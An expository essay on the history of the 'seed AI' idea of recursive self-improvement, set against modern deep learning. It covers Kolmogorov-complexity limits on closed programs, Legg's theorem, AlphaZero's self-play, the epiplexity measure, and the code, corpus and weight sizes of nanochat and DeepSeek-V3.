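# The small seed AI idea and data-hungry deep learning

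## What was a seed AI, and how small was it meant to be?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that begins below human ability, understands its own program, and repeatedly rewrites that program until it far exceeds human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s and set 2010 as the target date for finishing one. To build today's leading AI systems, engineers instead write a fairly short program and run it over a very large body of text on a very large number of chips. This produces a file of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way they would read a program. Much of the argument about AI risk developed around the idea of seed AI, and it isn't obvious which parts of that argument apply to today's systems.

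A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The training code is the human-readable program that defines these operations and the procedure for setting the weights. The corpus is the text and other data that the procedure runs on.

At the start the weights are random, so the output is noise. The training code takes a passage from the corpus, feeds the opening words to the network, and gets back a probability for every word fragment that might come next. It then looks up the fragment that really did come next and computes a loss, L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that fragment. A perfect guess has a loss of zero and a bad guess has a large one. Calculus gives the slope of L with respect to each weight w, and the code moves every weight a small step downhill:

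new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a step size that the engineers choose. The program then repeats the process with the next passage (in practice, a large batch of passages at once), and that is most of the logic. Training takes a lot of computation because there are many weights and many passages. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

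A network fresh from this process is a base model. It continues text well but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Laboratories then train it further on practice tasks, with graders (people, programs or other models) scoring its attempts. They usually add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and instructions without changing the weights. A successor is a new model that a laboratory trains with the help of an earlier one. The training pipeline consists of the code, corpus, practice tasks, graders, earlier models, hardware and staff.

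Training changes the weights, but the update rule above stays the same throughout unless an engineer edits it. A seed AI would be able to revise its own update rule.

### From Good's argument to Yudkowsky's program

The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the idea of a seed AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. Repeating this step would produce what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

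Good's machine already surpasses every human before the self-improvement loop starts, and his argument doesn't require it to be small or to edit its own source code. The paper's longest section, about twenty pages, is about cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that become active together. These resemble a neural network more than a self-editing program.

Yudkowsky moved the start of the loop to somewhere below the human level. The term was in use by September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished design document with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". The clearest short definition came the following year, in a mailing-list quarrel. Another member of the list had likened seed AI to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, answered that he had invented the term, and that it meant an AI that understands its own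 source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to a higher level of intelligence, redesigns itself again with the intelligence it has just gained, and carries on until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology. (Two days later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, allowed that researchers in artificial life might have reinvented the phrase for something else entirely.)

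"Understands" is the hardest part of that definition to meet. Many programs can modify programs without understanding what any line is for. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes random changes and keeps the ones that score well.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is the main source on what it would take to build a seed AI. It is a long strategy document that Yudkowsky kept revising through 2000 and into 2001, and it uses "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan begins with Flare, a new programming language in which programs carry notes about their own parts, so that other programs can work on them easily. Alongside Flare is Aicore, a framework of modules for reasoning about particular domains, the most important of which was source code. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have a visual cortex for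 images but nothing similar for code, and he wanted to give the AI an equivalent for code. The first commercial use would be finding bugs and cutting the cost of software.

Later, Aicore would learn to read raw machine code as easily as source code, so it could read every part of its own program. Yudkowsky didn't expect the self-improvement loop to take off at that point. He expected a superbly optimised design with some interesting new tricks, but not one that could do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. He left those abilities to a final project, Elisson, in which the programmers would explain to the AI everything about itself, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design, and give it the explicit goal of thinking better. His best existing example of a seed AI was the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, whose rules of thumb could modify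 other rules of thumb.

The most careful early text is a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Only Part III covers seed AI, and most of the chapter is about its prerequisite, general intelligence, which Yudkowsky analysed as five levels of organisation: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

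### Four ways of being small

In the early texts, how small a seed AI project was meant to be depends on whether you measure its code, team, hardware or data. People tend to remember the idea as a tiny program, as the word "seed" suggests.

In the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original coding and architectural design. He rejected both "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" and "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge". He thought earlier researchers had believed in such approaches because they had small projects and feeble computers, and so settled on accounts of the mind that promised success with those resources.

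By 2002 this had become a general complaint about the field. Yudkowsky called the search for one underlying process "physics envy" and blamed it for AI's history of broken promises. Neural networks were among his examples. He granted that they could learn any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning any problem where small improvements lead step by step to a solution with the computing power available. He regarded this as a useful tool but no substitute for a designed mind. He also remarked that early networks were advertised as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, when they should at most have been compared to an earthworm's. Large language models are more or less that generic tool with vastly more computing power and data, and one such model can write code, translate and prove theorems. Yudkowsky's condition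 about computing power was sound, but he seems to have badly underestimated how many problems would meet it.

His first practical milestones also relied on hand-building. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the parts to work first in isolation and then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning one whose every step the team had worked out beforehand.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the size of the team. He pictured one or two full-time developers at the start and a couple of dozen staff once a major sponsor appeared. He thought a group of that size could probably complete the project given unlimited time, but he feared that nanotechnological warfare would come first. He therefore wanted most of the labour to come from open-source volunteers and a commercial industry built on Aicore. He turned down venture capital partly because he thought a private company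 would have ten full-time developers, while an open project could have one and a thousand volunteers.

His budget figures ranged just as widely. A budget of $100,000 to $1 million would keep one or two projects going, around $10 million would pay for full-time development teams, and with $100 million to $1 billion the institute "should definitely be able to make it".

Yudkowsky scaled back the plan after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, adding a note at the top of the document that declared much of it obsolete. He wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary, dropped open-source development, and changed the timeline to three stages of a seed AI from a private research team. He attributed the changes to a better understanding of the problem, set out in a new version of his design document. Yudkowsky (2000) had announced that version in May, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman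 AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The familiar image of a few people in a room building a mind comes from this revision. The revision rests on a theory that nobody had tested, and Yudkowsky himself wrote only that fewer resources *may* be enough, keeping the old plan as a fallback if the problem proved harder.

The seed looks smallest today in its hardware needs, which seemed large at the time. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed "massive hardware" first among the three things he needed, ahead of open-source volunteers and the will of the computing community. He worried that ordinary software no longer used all the power of new chips, which would leave chip makers short of money. He therefore wanted to promote what he called scalable software, programs that get qualitatively better, and not merely faster, with more computing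 power. The chess machine Deep Blue was one of his examples. He was thus interested in scale from the beginning, but mainly as a way to get hardware for the seed.

Yudkowsky thought the institute's own machines might be enough for the final run, or that it might rent adequate hardware "for a few days and a couple of million bucks". If adequate hardware didn't exist yet, the researchers would keep working and try again on a better supercomputer. He had earlier wanted to spread the program across the Internet, but gave that up mainly because it would attract public and political opposition. In the 2002 chapter, he estimated that the raw computing power of a human brain was enormously greater than that of any existing supercomputer. He also noted that a project with an important result might raise enough money for hundreds of times more computing power than it had started with. The seed might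 therefore begin on modest machines, but he did not promise that it would finish on them.

The seed was meant to need little data, though, or at least data plays a very small part in the early texts. In June 1999 a correspondent asked whether the AI would live in a toy world or have full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky replied that AIs do need a sensory environment to ground their thoughts, and that code already gives them one richer than any that humans have seen. The AI would mainly study the material it was made of. Its knowledge of other domains would come from modules that programmers wrote and from rules of thumb that the AIs worked out and shared. This plan called for a lot of human input, but in the form of design work rather than a large body of text to learn from.

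In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that one might program a child's mind and then educate it. He likened the child's brain to a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", a passage Yampolskiy (2015) quotes at the start of a survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Turing estimated that an adult mind would require about a billion bits of program and some sixty programmers of his own calibre to write it. Hall (2007) calculated that bringing up a child machine would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

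Turing's child machine was to have little code and a long education, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI was to have a great deal of code and hardly any education. Turing's plan is much closer to how laboratories now build AI, except that he expected the machine to need about as much education as a human child gets, and a modern training corpus contains far more than that.

### What the seed had to have already

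Yudkowsky said outright that a seed AI does not get around the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement yields nothing until there is some intelligence to do the improving. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". A common short account, found in the entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, misses this. It describes a seed AI as a program that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", probably starts with minimal intelligence, and evolves over many iterations to human level or beyond. The account is partly right, because the plan has the seed begin dumber than a human, but in 2002 Yudkowsky described the starting point as a complete but "imbecilic" mind.

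His reason is what he called a chicken-and-egg limit on having the AI help build itself. The AI can't help until its parts work together as a mind, and at first that mind is very weak. A weak mind can understand only small, simple parts of a complicated system, whether that system is itself or something else. So the young AI would have to work on small pieces of its own code, toward clear numerical targets that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky thought that even this could be worth having, since programs, unlike people, don't get bored with fiddly optimisation.

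"Without human intervention" is wrong too, at least for the early years. Yudkowsky divided development into epochs according to who is doing the work:

- At first the AI adds no more than an ordinary optimising compiler does, the standard tool that makes a program run faster without changing what it does.
- Later it understands a handful of its own components and improves them, but this serves as a measure of progress and hardly speeds anything up.
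- Later still it takes over a significant share of the labour, while the creative steps come almost entirely from the programmers.
- In the last epoch on his list, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement and the programmers are better at it, or have more time.

The AI catches up with its programmers and overtakes them only after the end of that list, and it might continue without them only at some later point. Yudkowsky said that he had no idea where that later point was or how fast things would go after it. On his account, whether the AI can continue alone depends on whether the improvements it can see at one stage are enough to take it to the next, where it can see new ones. If they aren't, the process stalls until a human helps.

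Yudkowsky did concede that bootstrapping from an unintelligent core must be possible in principle, since evolution began with no intelligence and still produced human beings. He found the thought disturbing because he could not see how to give such a process anything like human morality. This short parenthesis in a long chapter is arguably the passage that best anticipates the present, because training a network from random weights is also a blind procedure, in the sense that the update rule improves the network without any understanding of it.

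Yudkowsky later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. He said the theory in the 2002 chapter was no longer useful for building an AI from scratch, though it was still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. The early texts are therefore good evidence of the original idea of a seed AI, but not of what Yudkowsky or anyone else believes now.

### Three roles in one program

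In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky split any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, the material the improver works on. In biological evolution, natural selection is the improver and genes are the content base. In human culture, the human brain is the improver and knowledge is the content base. Both processes can speed up, because new material makes further material easier to find. But natural selection did not become smarter as genes improved, and brains have stayed much the same while knowledge grew rapidly. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base make the improver itself more intelligent. He knew of no example in nature, and a seed AI was supposed to be the first.

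On this definition, training a neural network is at most a weak process. The update rule is the improver and the weights are the content base, but the rule stays the same however much the weights improve. A strong process needs some way for the weights to change the improver.

Yampolskiy pointed out that after enough rewrites, most of a seed AI's original source code will be gone, and asked what the "self" in self-improvement then refers to. He suggested thinking of the system as building a different and better system with the same goals, though whether the goals carry over is a separate problem. He also distinguished direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect kinds, such as human scientists using ever better software to write the next version. He thought the human case didn't properly count as self-improvement, since the scientists themselves stay the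 same.

The puzzle gets easier if one stops asking what the seed *is* and asks what jobs it had. There were three:

- The starting point is all that is needed to begin. Whoever has it can grow the rest.
- The improver does the improving.
- The thing improved is what gets changed.

The last two are Yudkowsky's improver and content base. The word "seed" adds the first, which made size seem so important because a small starting point is easy to build in secret, copy and steal.

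In the mature seed AI, a single program was to fill three roles. It would be what the researchers started with, what did the rewriting, and what got rewritten. Even on paper, this holds only for the later epochs, because the programmers do most of the improving in the early ones. Everything that mattered would be in that one program, so anyone who controlled it would control the whole process. A modern laboratory has training code, weights, a corpus, graders, chips and several thousand employees, and it's far from clear that any one of these is the seed. The remaining question is what fills each of the three roles now.

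## How much can a program improve without information from outside?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was to learn mainly by studying its own code. An old objection is that a program with no input can only rearrange what its programmers put into it, so it can't gain new abilities. Part of this objection can be proved if what a program contains is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, but that measure is a poor guide to what the program can do.

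The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives the example of a string of n ones. The program "print n ones" produces it, and the only part that grows is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. A million ones therefore take about 20 bits, plus a fixed number for the print instruction. A million coin flips almost certainly need about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to cover all the possible strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting result that the chance that a random string can be shortened by c bits or more is below 1 in 2^c.

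The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. K can't be computed in general. Any program that prints an object shows that K is at most the length of that program, but there is usually no way to rule out every shorter program. A given formal system can't prove that any specific string has a K above some fixed limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nearly all the useful results about real programs are upper bounds on K.

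### A ceiling for closed programs

Take a deterministic program n bits long, give it no input and no random numbers, and run it for t steps. Call the entire contents of its memory s. Anyone who wants to reproduce s needs only the program, the number t, and a short fixed instruction to run the one for the number of steps given by the other. So:

K(s) ≤ n + log t + 2 log log t + c

The log t term encodes the digits of t, the 2 log log t term marks where those digits end, and c covers the fixed instruction. If t is 10^20, log t is about 66 and the marker takes about 12 more bits. Running the program for 10^20 steps therefore adds at most about 80 bits to its complexity, or as much as ten characters of plain text.

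Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the winner of the final tournament. The winner's biology might be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity (K) is no higher than the program's. Someone who made a few million random changes to the organisms from outside the program would raise K enormously and presumably ruin them.

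In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, asked a mailing list used by Yudkowsky's readers for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents get no outside information on how to improve and face no outside test that they didn't choose (Mahoney 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). One respondent suggested assuming that a machine can't output a machine of greater complexity, which is nearly right. Peter de Blanc, quoted by McCabe (2008) in the same thread, described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. This machine has infinitely many distinct descendants, and only finitely many programs have a K below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the original. But their complexity grows extremely slowly. Model number one million is about 20 bits more complex than the first, and it is no better at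 anything.

Mahoney came back in September with a draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, and a self-improving program that he called rather trivial. In Yampolskiy's account of the draft, a goal is a function that gives every output a score. A program has that goal if more running time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. One program improves on another, roughly, if both have the goal and the improved one scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program is the first in an endless series in which each program writes one that improves on it. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, for the same reason as above: the first program and the number n are enough to regenerate it. The billionth program can be only about 30 bits more complex than the first, plus a small overhead. Yampolskiy took this to imply that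 very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That conclusion requires a further premise, that a program has to become more complex to become more able.

The draft's definitions were also a problem. In *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008) objected that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because a self-rewriting program can always be redescribed as a fixed program that changes the contents of its memory. Mahoney agreed, and admitted that his definitions didn't separate self-improvement from any simple program whose output gets better with more time. He suggested instead that a self-improving system should use only information available at the start, know its goal and be able to test its own progress. He said that machine learning, human education and evolution don't qualify.

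Denis's objection also applies to the contrast between a seed AI that rewrites its code and a training program that changes its weights. Mathematically, both are fixed machines that change their memory, so the contrast can only be about which parts of the process each can change.

### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg proved the best-known result connecting complexity with ability, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He studied predictors, which are programs that read the start of a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor can learn a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. Legg allowed predictors unlimited computing time, memory and observations, and considered only sequences that some program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

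No predictor can learn all of these sequences, because anyone who has the predictor can build a sequence that defeats it. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier symbols, so every guess is wrong. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the previous symbol will repeat, the sequence that defeats it is 101010..., which is about as simple as a sequence can be. In general, the program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the program can print whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right about half the time at best.

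The theorem takes one more step. Suppose that some predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) plus a constant. Therefore:

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg also showed that a predictor of roughly this size exists. Of the fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length n or less, some number h print forever. Storing h in the predictor takes about n bits. To predict the next symbol, the predictor runs all the short programs side by side until h of them have printed far enough, discards those whose output disagrees with what it has observed, and copies the next symbol from one that remains. Early on, the h programs may include some that later stop. After enough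 symbols, only programs that never stop are left, and the predictor can identify the right one from its observations.

For n = 1,000 this means running more than 10^301 programs at once, so nobody will ever build it. But the construction shows that the n bits are there to supply h. The observations are enough to choose among candidate programs, but they can't supply h, because no general method exists for working out which programs run forever. More data doesn't get around the theorem, because Legg has already given the predictor all the data there is.

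The theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to some complexity, and a predictor that only has to learn some sequences can be tiny. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, no matter how complicated its beginning is. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a random string of a billion bits repeated endlessly, because it gets those bits by reading them. Training a neural network on a corpus is much closer to this last case.

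Legg also showed that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits. If computing time is unlimited, then, the only sequences that need a complex predictor are those that take extremely long to generate. This is no help in practice, because after 100 symbols the predictor would need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps. The difficulty returns if the predictor has to be fast. Flipping a guess takes almost no computation, so the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also fast to compute, and Legg pointed out that the theorem carries over to measures of complexity that take time into account.

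To produce a sequence like that, the world would have to contain something like a running copy of the predictor and do the opposite of whatever the copy predicted. An opponent in a game or a trader in a market might come close, but grammar and the weather don't.

Self-modification doesn't avoid this limit either, because even a program that rewrites itself completely as it reads counts as a predictor if it always returns a guess. Legg showed that beyond a complexity on the order of 1,000 bits, a given formal system can't prove, of any particular predictor, that it learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. In 2000, Yudkowsky expected the theory to come before the program, but in deep learning the programs have mostly come first.

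### A ceiling is not a floor

Yudkowsky called one argument against seed AI from these results a non sequitur. The argument is that a closed program can't become powerful, because it can't raise its K and powerful predictors need a high K. I think most readers who write out the steps will agree with him.

A program needs a high K for universal success, but adding bits doesn't necessarily add ability. Yudkowsky noted that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises K. A given program also usually falls short of the ability its K allows. A similar proof limits which programs a solver can sort into those that eventually stop and those that run forever. A solver with 500 internal states could at most sort all machines with up to about 500 states, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if one managed all machines with up to 50.

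The argument later resurfaced on Twitter, and the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* quotes and answers it. In this version, the AI starts as the shortest program that predicts the world to a given standard. A better predictor would have to be longer, so the AI couldn't write it. The post replies that a better predictor may well be simpler, because a full description of a bad reasoner has to include all the particular ways it goes wrong. One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them is longer and less accurate than one that uses the equation of a parabola. Another commenter points out that a seed AI written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program at its level, so it has plenty of room to improve.

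### What a corpus adds

Training a network on a corpus opens the system. Anyone who has the training code, the corpus and the random choices made along the way (the initial weights and the order of the passages, for instance) can repeat the training and get the same weights. A description of those ingredients is therefore also a description of the weights:

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(corpus) + K(random choices) + c

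If the random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short starting number into a long random-looking string, they add only the length of that starting number. Without a corpus, the weights can therefore fill an enormous file and still have a K barely above that of the training code. Adding a corpus raises the upper bound on K by up to the complexity of the corpus. The weights may not reach that bound, since the inequality also holds for training code that ignores its corpus.

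This also explains how data can matter so much even though Legg's theorem already allows unlimited data. The theorem applies to the training code as a learner that has not yet read any data, and the code stays short whatever it reads later. The trained network is a different predictor that can store much of the corpus, so its K can be far higher, and the theorem's limit on it rises accordingly.

No closed program can work out everything a corpus supplies. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that if someone flips a coin and hides the result, an AI can't work out which way it landed or build a cleverer successor that knows. The same is true of most of history and geography and a good deal of biology, but not of mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that looking at the stars tells you where in the universe you are, but teaches you hardly any mathematics that you couldn't have worked out with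 your eyes shut. A closed program with unlimited memory could simulate whole civilisations and read their books. He allowed that it might be more limited "if it's just running on a laptop computer or something", which is a large concession for anyone who wants to build one.

In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cited Legg's theorem and guessed that the lower limit on the size of a self-improving system is the complexity of its hardware or programming language, plus a model of its environment "of unknown complexity". For a board game, the environment is known because the rules define it.

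### AlphaZero as an experiment

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is about as close to a closed system as any famous AI has come. The designers gave it the rules of a game but no human games to study. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to select which lines of play to examine, and produces better move probabilities than the network's. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search. The training code then adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimate closer to the actual result. AlphaZero plays the next games with the new weights.

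For chess, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate about 44 million games in nine hours. AlphaZero then played a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 28 and drawing the rest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. What its network had learned made up for examining nearly 900 times fewer positions.

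The same design also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this surprising, since programmers had previously relied on methods specific to each game. In Go, nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, even though it didn't exploit the symmetries of the Go board.

Writing down the number 44 million takes about 25 bits. If the random choices come from a generator with a short starting number, the champion and a network that moves at random differ in complexity by roughly those 25 bits. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes the same point, that AlphaZero has the same source code after one game as after 10^20 games, apart from about four characters that set how many games to play.

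A closed program can improve a great deal. Mahoney left machine learning off his list of self-improving processes, but AlphaZero seems to pass his test, since it uses nothing from outside, has a definite goal and can check its progress by playing. It also does a little of what Yudkowsky asked of a strongly self-improving process. Better weights improve its search, which then produces better targets for training the weights. But the search procedure and the update rule never change.

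Not every closed loop works this well. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler applied to its own source code, which might make itself 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and soon find nothing more to improve. The complexity bound is the same for the compiler and for AlphaZero, so it can't be used to predict which loop will stop improving. A more plausible explanation is that the rules of chess have an enormous number of consequences to discover, and a program can check them perfectly and with little effort because the rules also determine who won. Few problems outside games and mathematics can be checked so easily and reliably, and laboratories that now use self-play on practical tasks generally start from a language model already trained on a large corpus.

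### Counting what a limited learner can extract

K does not reflect AlphaZero's improvement because it leaves out computing time. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, and its K might well be lower than AlphaZero's. But chess has about 10^47 positions, and visiting each of them once at 80,000 a second would take around 4 × 10^34 years, so the program could not choose even its first move in any practical amount of time.

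The same omission spoils a short impossibility proof by Yampolskiy. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. Then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "can" means "can eventually, by any route, including building something else to do it", a sense in which AlphaZero could beat Stockfish before it had played any games.

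Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure in January 2026 that puts the time limit back. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from the idea that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. Let X be the data and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within T, pick the one that minimises

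|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to write down the data using the program. The epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of these two terms. The other term's value for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to a learner with this much computing time.

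Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program ("every string is equally likely") predicts them as well as any other. A simple repeating pattern has little of either. The new measure differs from K on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. That output has a tiny K, because a short program and a short starting number produce all of it. But no reasonably fast program can tell it from real coin flips, so for a learner with limited time it has nearly maximal entropy and nothing to learn. Computation alone has turned a short string into a long one that, for that learner, is full of new random information.

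To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and add up, over the whole run, the difference between the loss on each new piece of data and the loss the finished network would have had on it. If the loss averages 3.5 bits per token over a million tokens, and the finished network would have averaged 3, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls at once and then stops. They admit that this method isn't rigorous, and they also give a slower, more careful one in which a second network learns from samples that the first one generates. The quicker method typically gives estimates several times higher, but the two correlate well across the datasets they tried.

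Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are either on or off, and every cell updates according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 the models learned everything almost immediately, and with rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure. The three programs are the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning. The length of a program therefore doesn't predict how much a model can learn from the data it generates.

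The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues wrote out each game in a large collection of online chess games in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information in the classical sense, but working out the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves. Models trained on the version with the position first extracted more structure, though the difference disappeared when they had little computing power.

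Epiplexity is better suited than K to the question of what a seed could teach itself, but it also has weaknesses. The theory guarantees less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove only that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, and the proof relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography. High epiplexity also doesn't mean that the structure it measures is useful for any particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on the idea, found that how well an observer can predict a representation may not match how useful it is to a later learner.

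How much a learner can get from data also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a simulator can teach a risk model a lot, but that the epiplexity of its output may collapse if the learner gets the simulator's source code. A seed AI was supposed to have all its own source code, but AlphaZero suggests that such a program could still have a lot to learn. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess from the start and still needed millions of games to learn to play well, because there is no quick way to get from the rules to a good move.

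The same accounting applies to a corpus of human text. Finzi and colleagues report that the epiplexity of a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content. K(corpus) is therefore a very loose upper bound in the inequality for the weights, since most of those bits are details that no model could have predicted with a practical amount of compute and that few tasks will need.

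## How large are the code, the data and the weights of a modern system?

The code for a complete small chatbot fits in a third of a megabyte. Its training text is about 160,000 times larger than the code, and its trained weights are about 3,400 times larger than the code.

Nanochat is a chatbot that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built as a teaching project. Its code covers every stage, from splitting text into tokens (the word fragments a model processes) to the web page where a user types questions. Karpathy (2025) counts 333,989 characters in 8,304 lines and 44 files. The cheapest training run takes under four hours on eight rented chips and costs about $100. He says that talking to the resulting model is a bit like talking to a kindergartener.

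DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example of a large system. Stronger open models have come out since, but V3's technical report gives every figure the arithmetic needs except the size of the code. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing component selects a few of many sub-networks for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time.

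| | nanochat, $100 version (October 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V3 ÷ nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 334 KB | not published | – |
| Corpus, tokens | 11.2 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1,300 |
| Corpus, bytes | 54 GB | about 71 TB | 1,300 |
| Parameters (number of weights) | 561 million | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 1,200 (active: 66) |
| Weights, bytes | 1.1 GB at 2 bytes each | 671 GB at 1 byte each | 600 |
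| Training compute, FLOP | 3.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 87,000 |
| Corpus bytes per byte of code | 160,000 | – | – |
| Corpus bytes per byte of weights | 48 | about 106 | 2.2 |

Karpathy's recipe uses 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 11.2 billion tokens. A token averages 4.8 characters, and an English character takes one byte, so the corpus is about 54 GB. The download is 24 GB because the files are compressed (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). DeepSeek gives only the token count for V3, so the table applies the same 4.8 bytes per token. This estimate is rough, since V3 splits text differently and its training data includes a lot of Chinese and program code.

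The compute row uses a standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each active weight once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight per token. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, for a total of six, because the program has to compute one slope for each weight and another for each signal passing between layers. For nanochat the rule gives 6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion, or 3.8 × 10^19, and Karpathy's figure is 4 × 10^19. For V3 it gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24. The rule leaves out the operations needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which add little unless the passages are very long.

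The code hardly grows as the model gets larger. To go from 20 layers to 26, Karpathy downloads more text, changes the number that sets the depth, and halves the batch on each chip. A 32-layer version has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 38 billion tokens for about $800. It takes 11 times as much computation as the 20-layer version, but its launch script is only slightly different. According to the later *nanochat* documentation, by spring 2026 the program calculated all its other settings from the depth alone.

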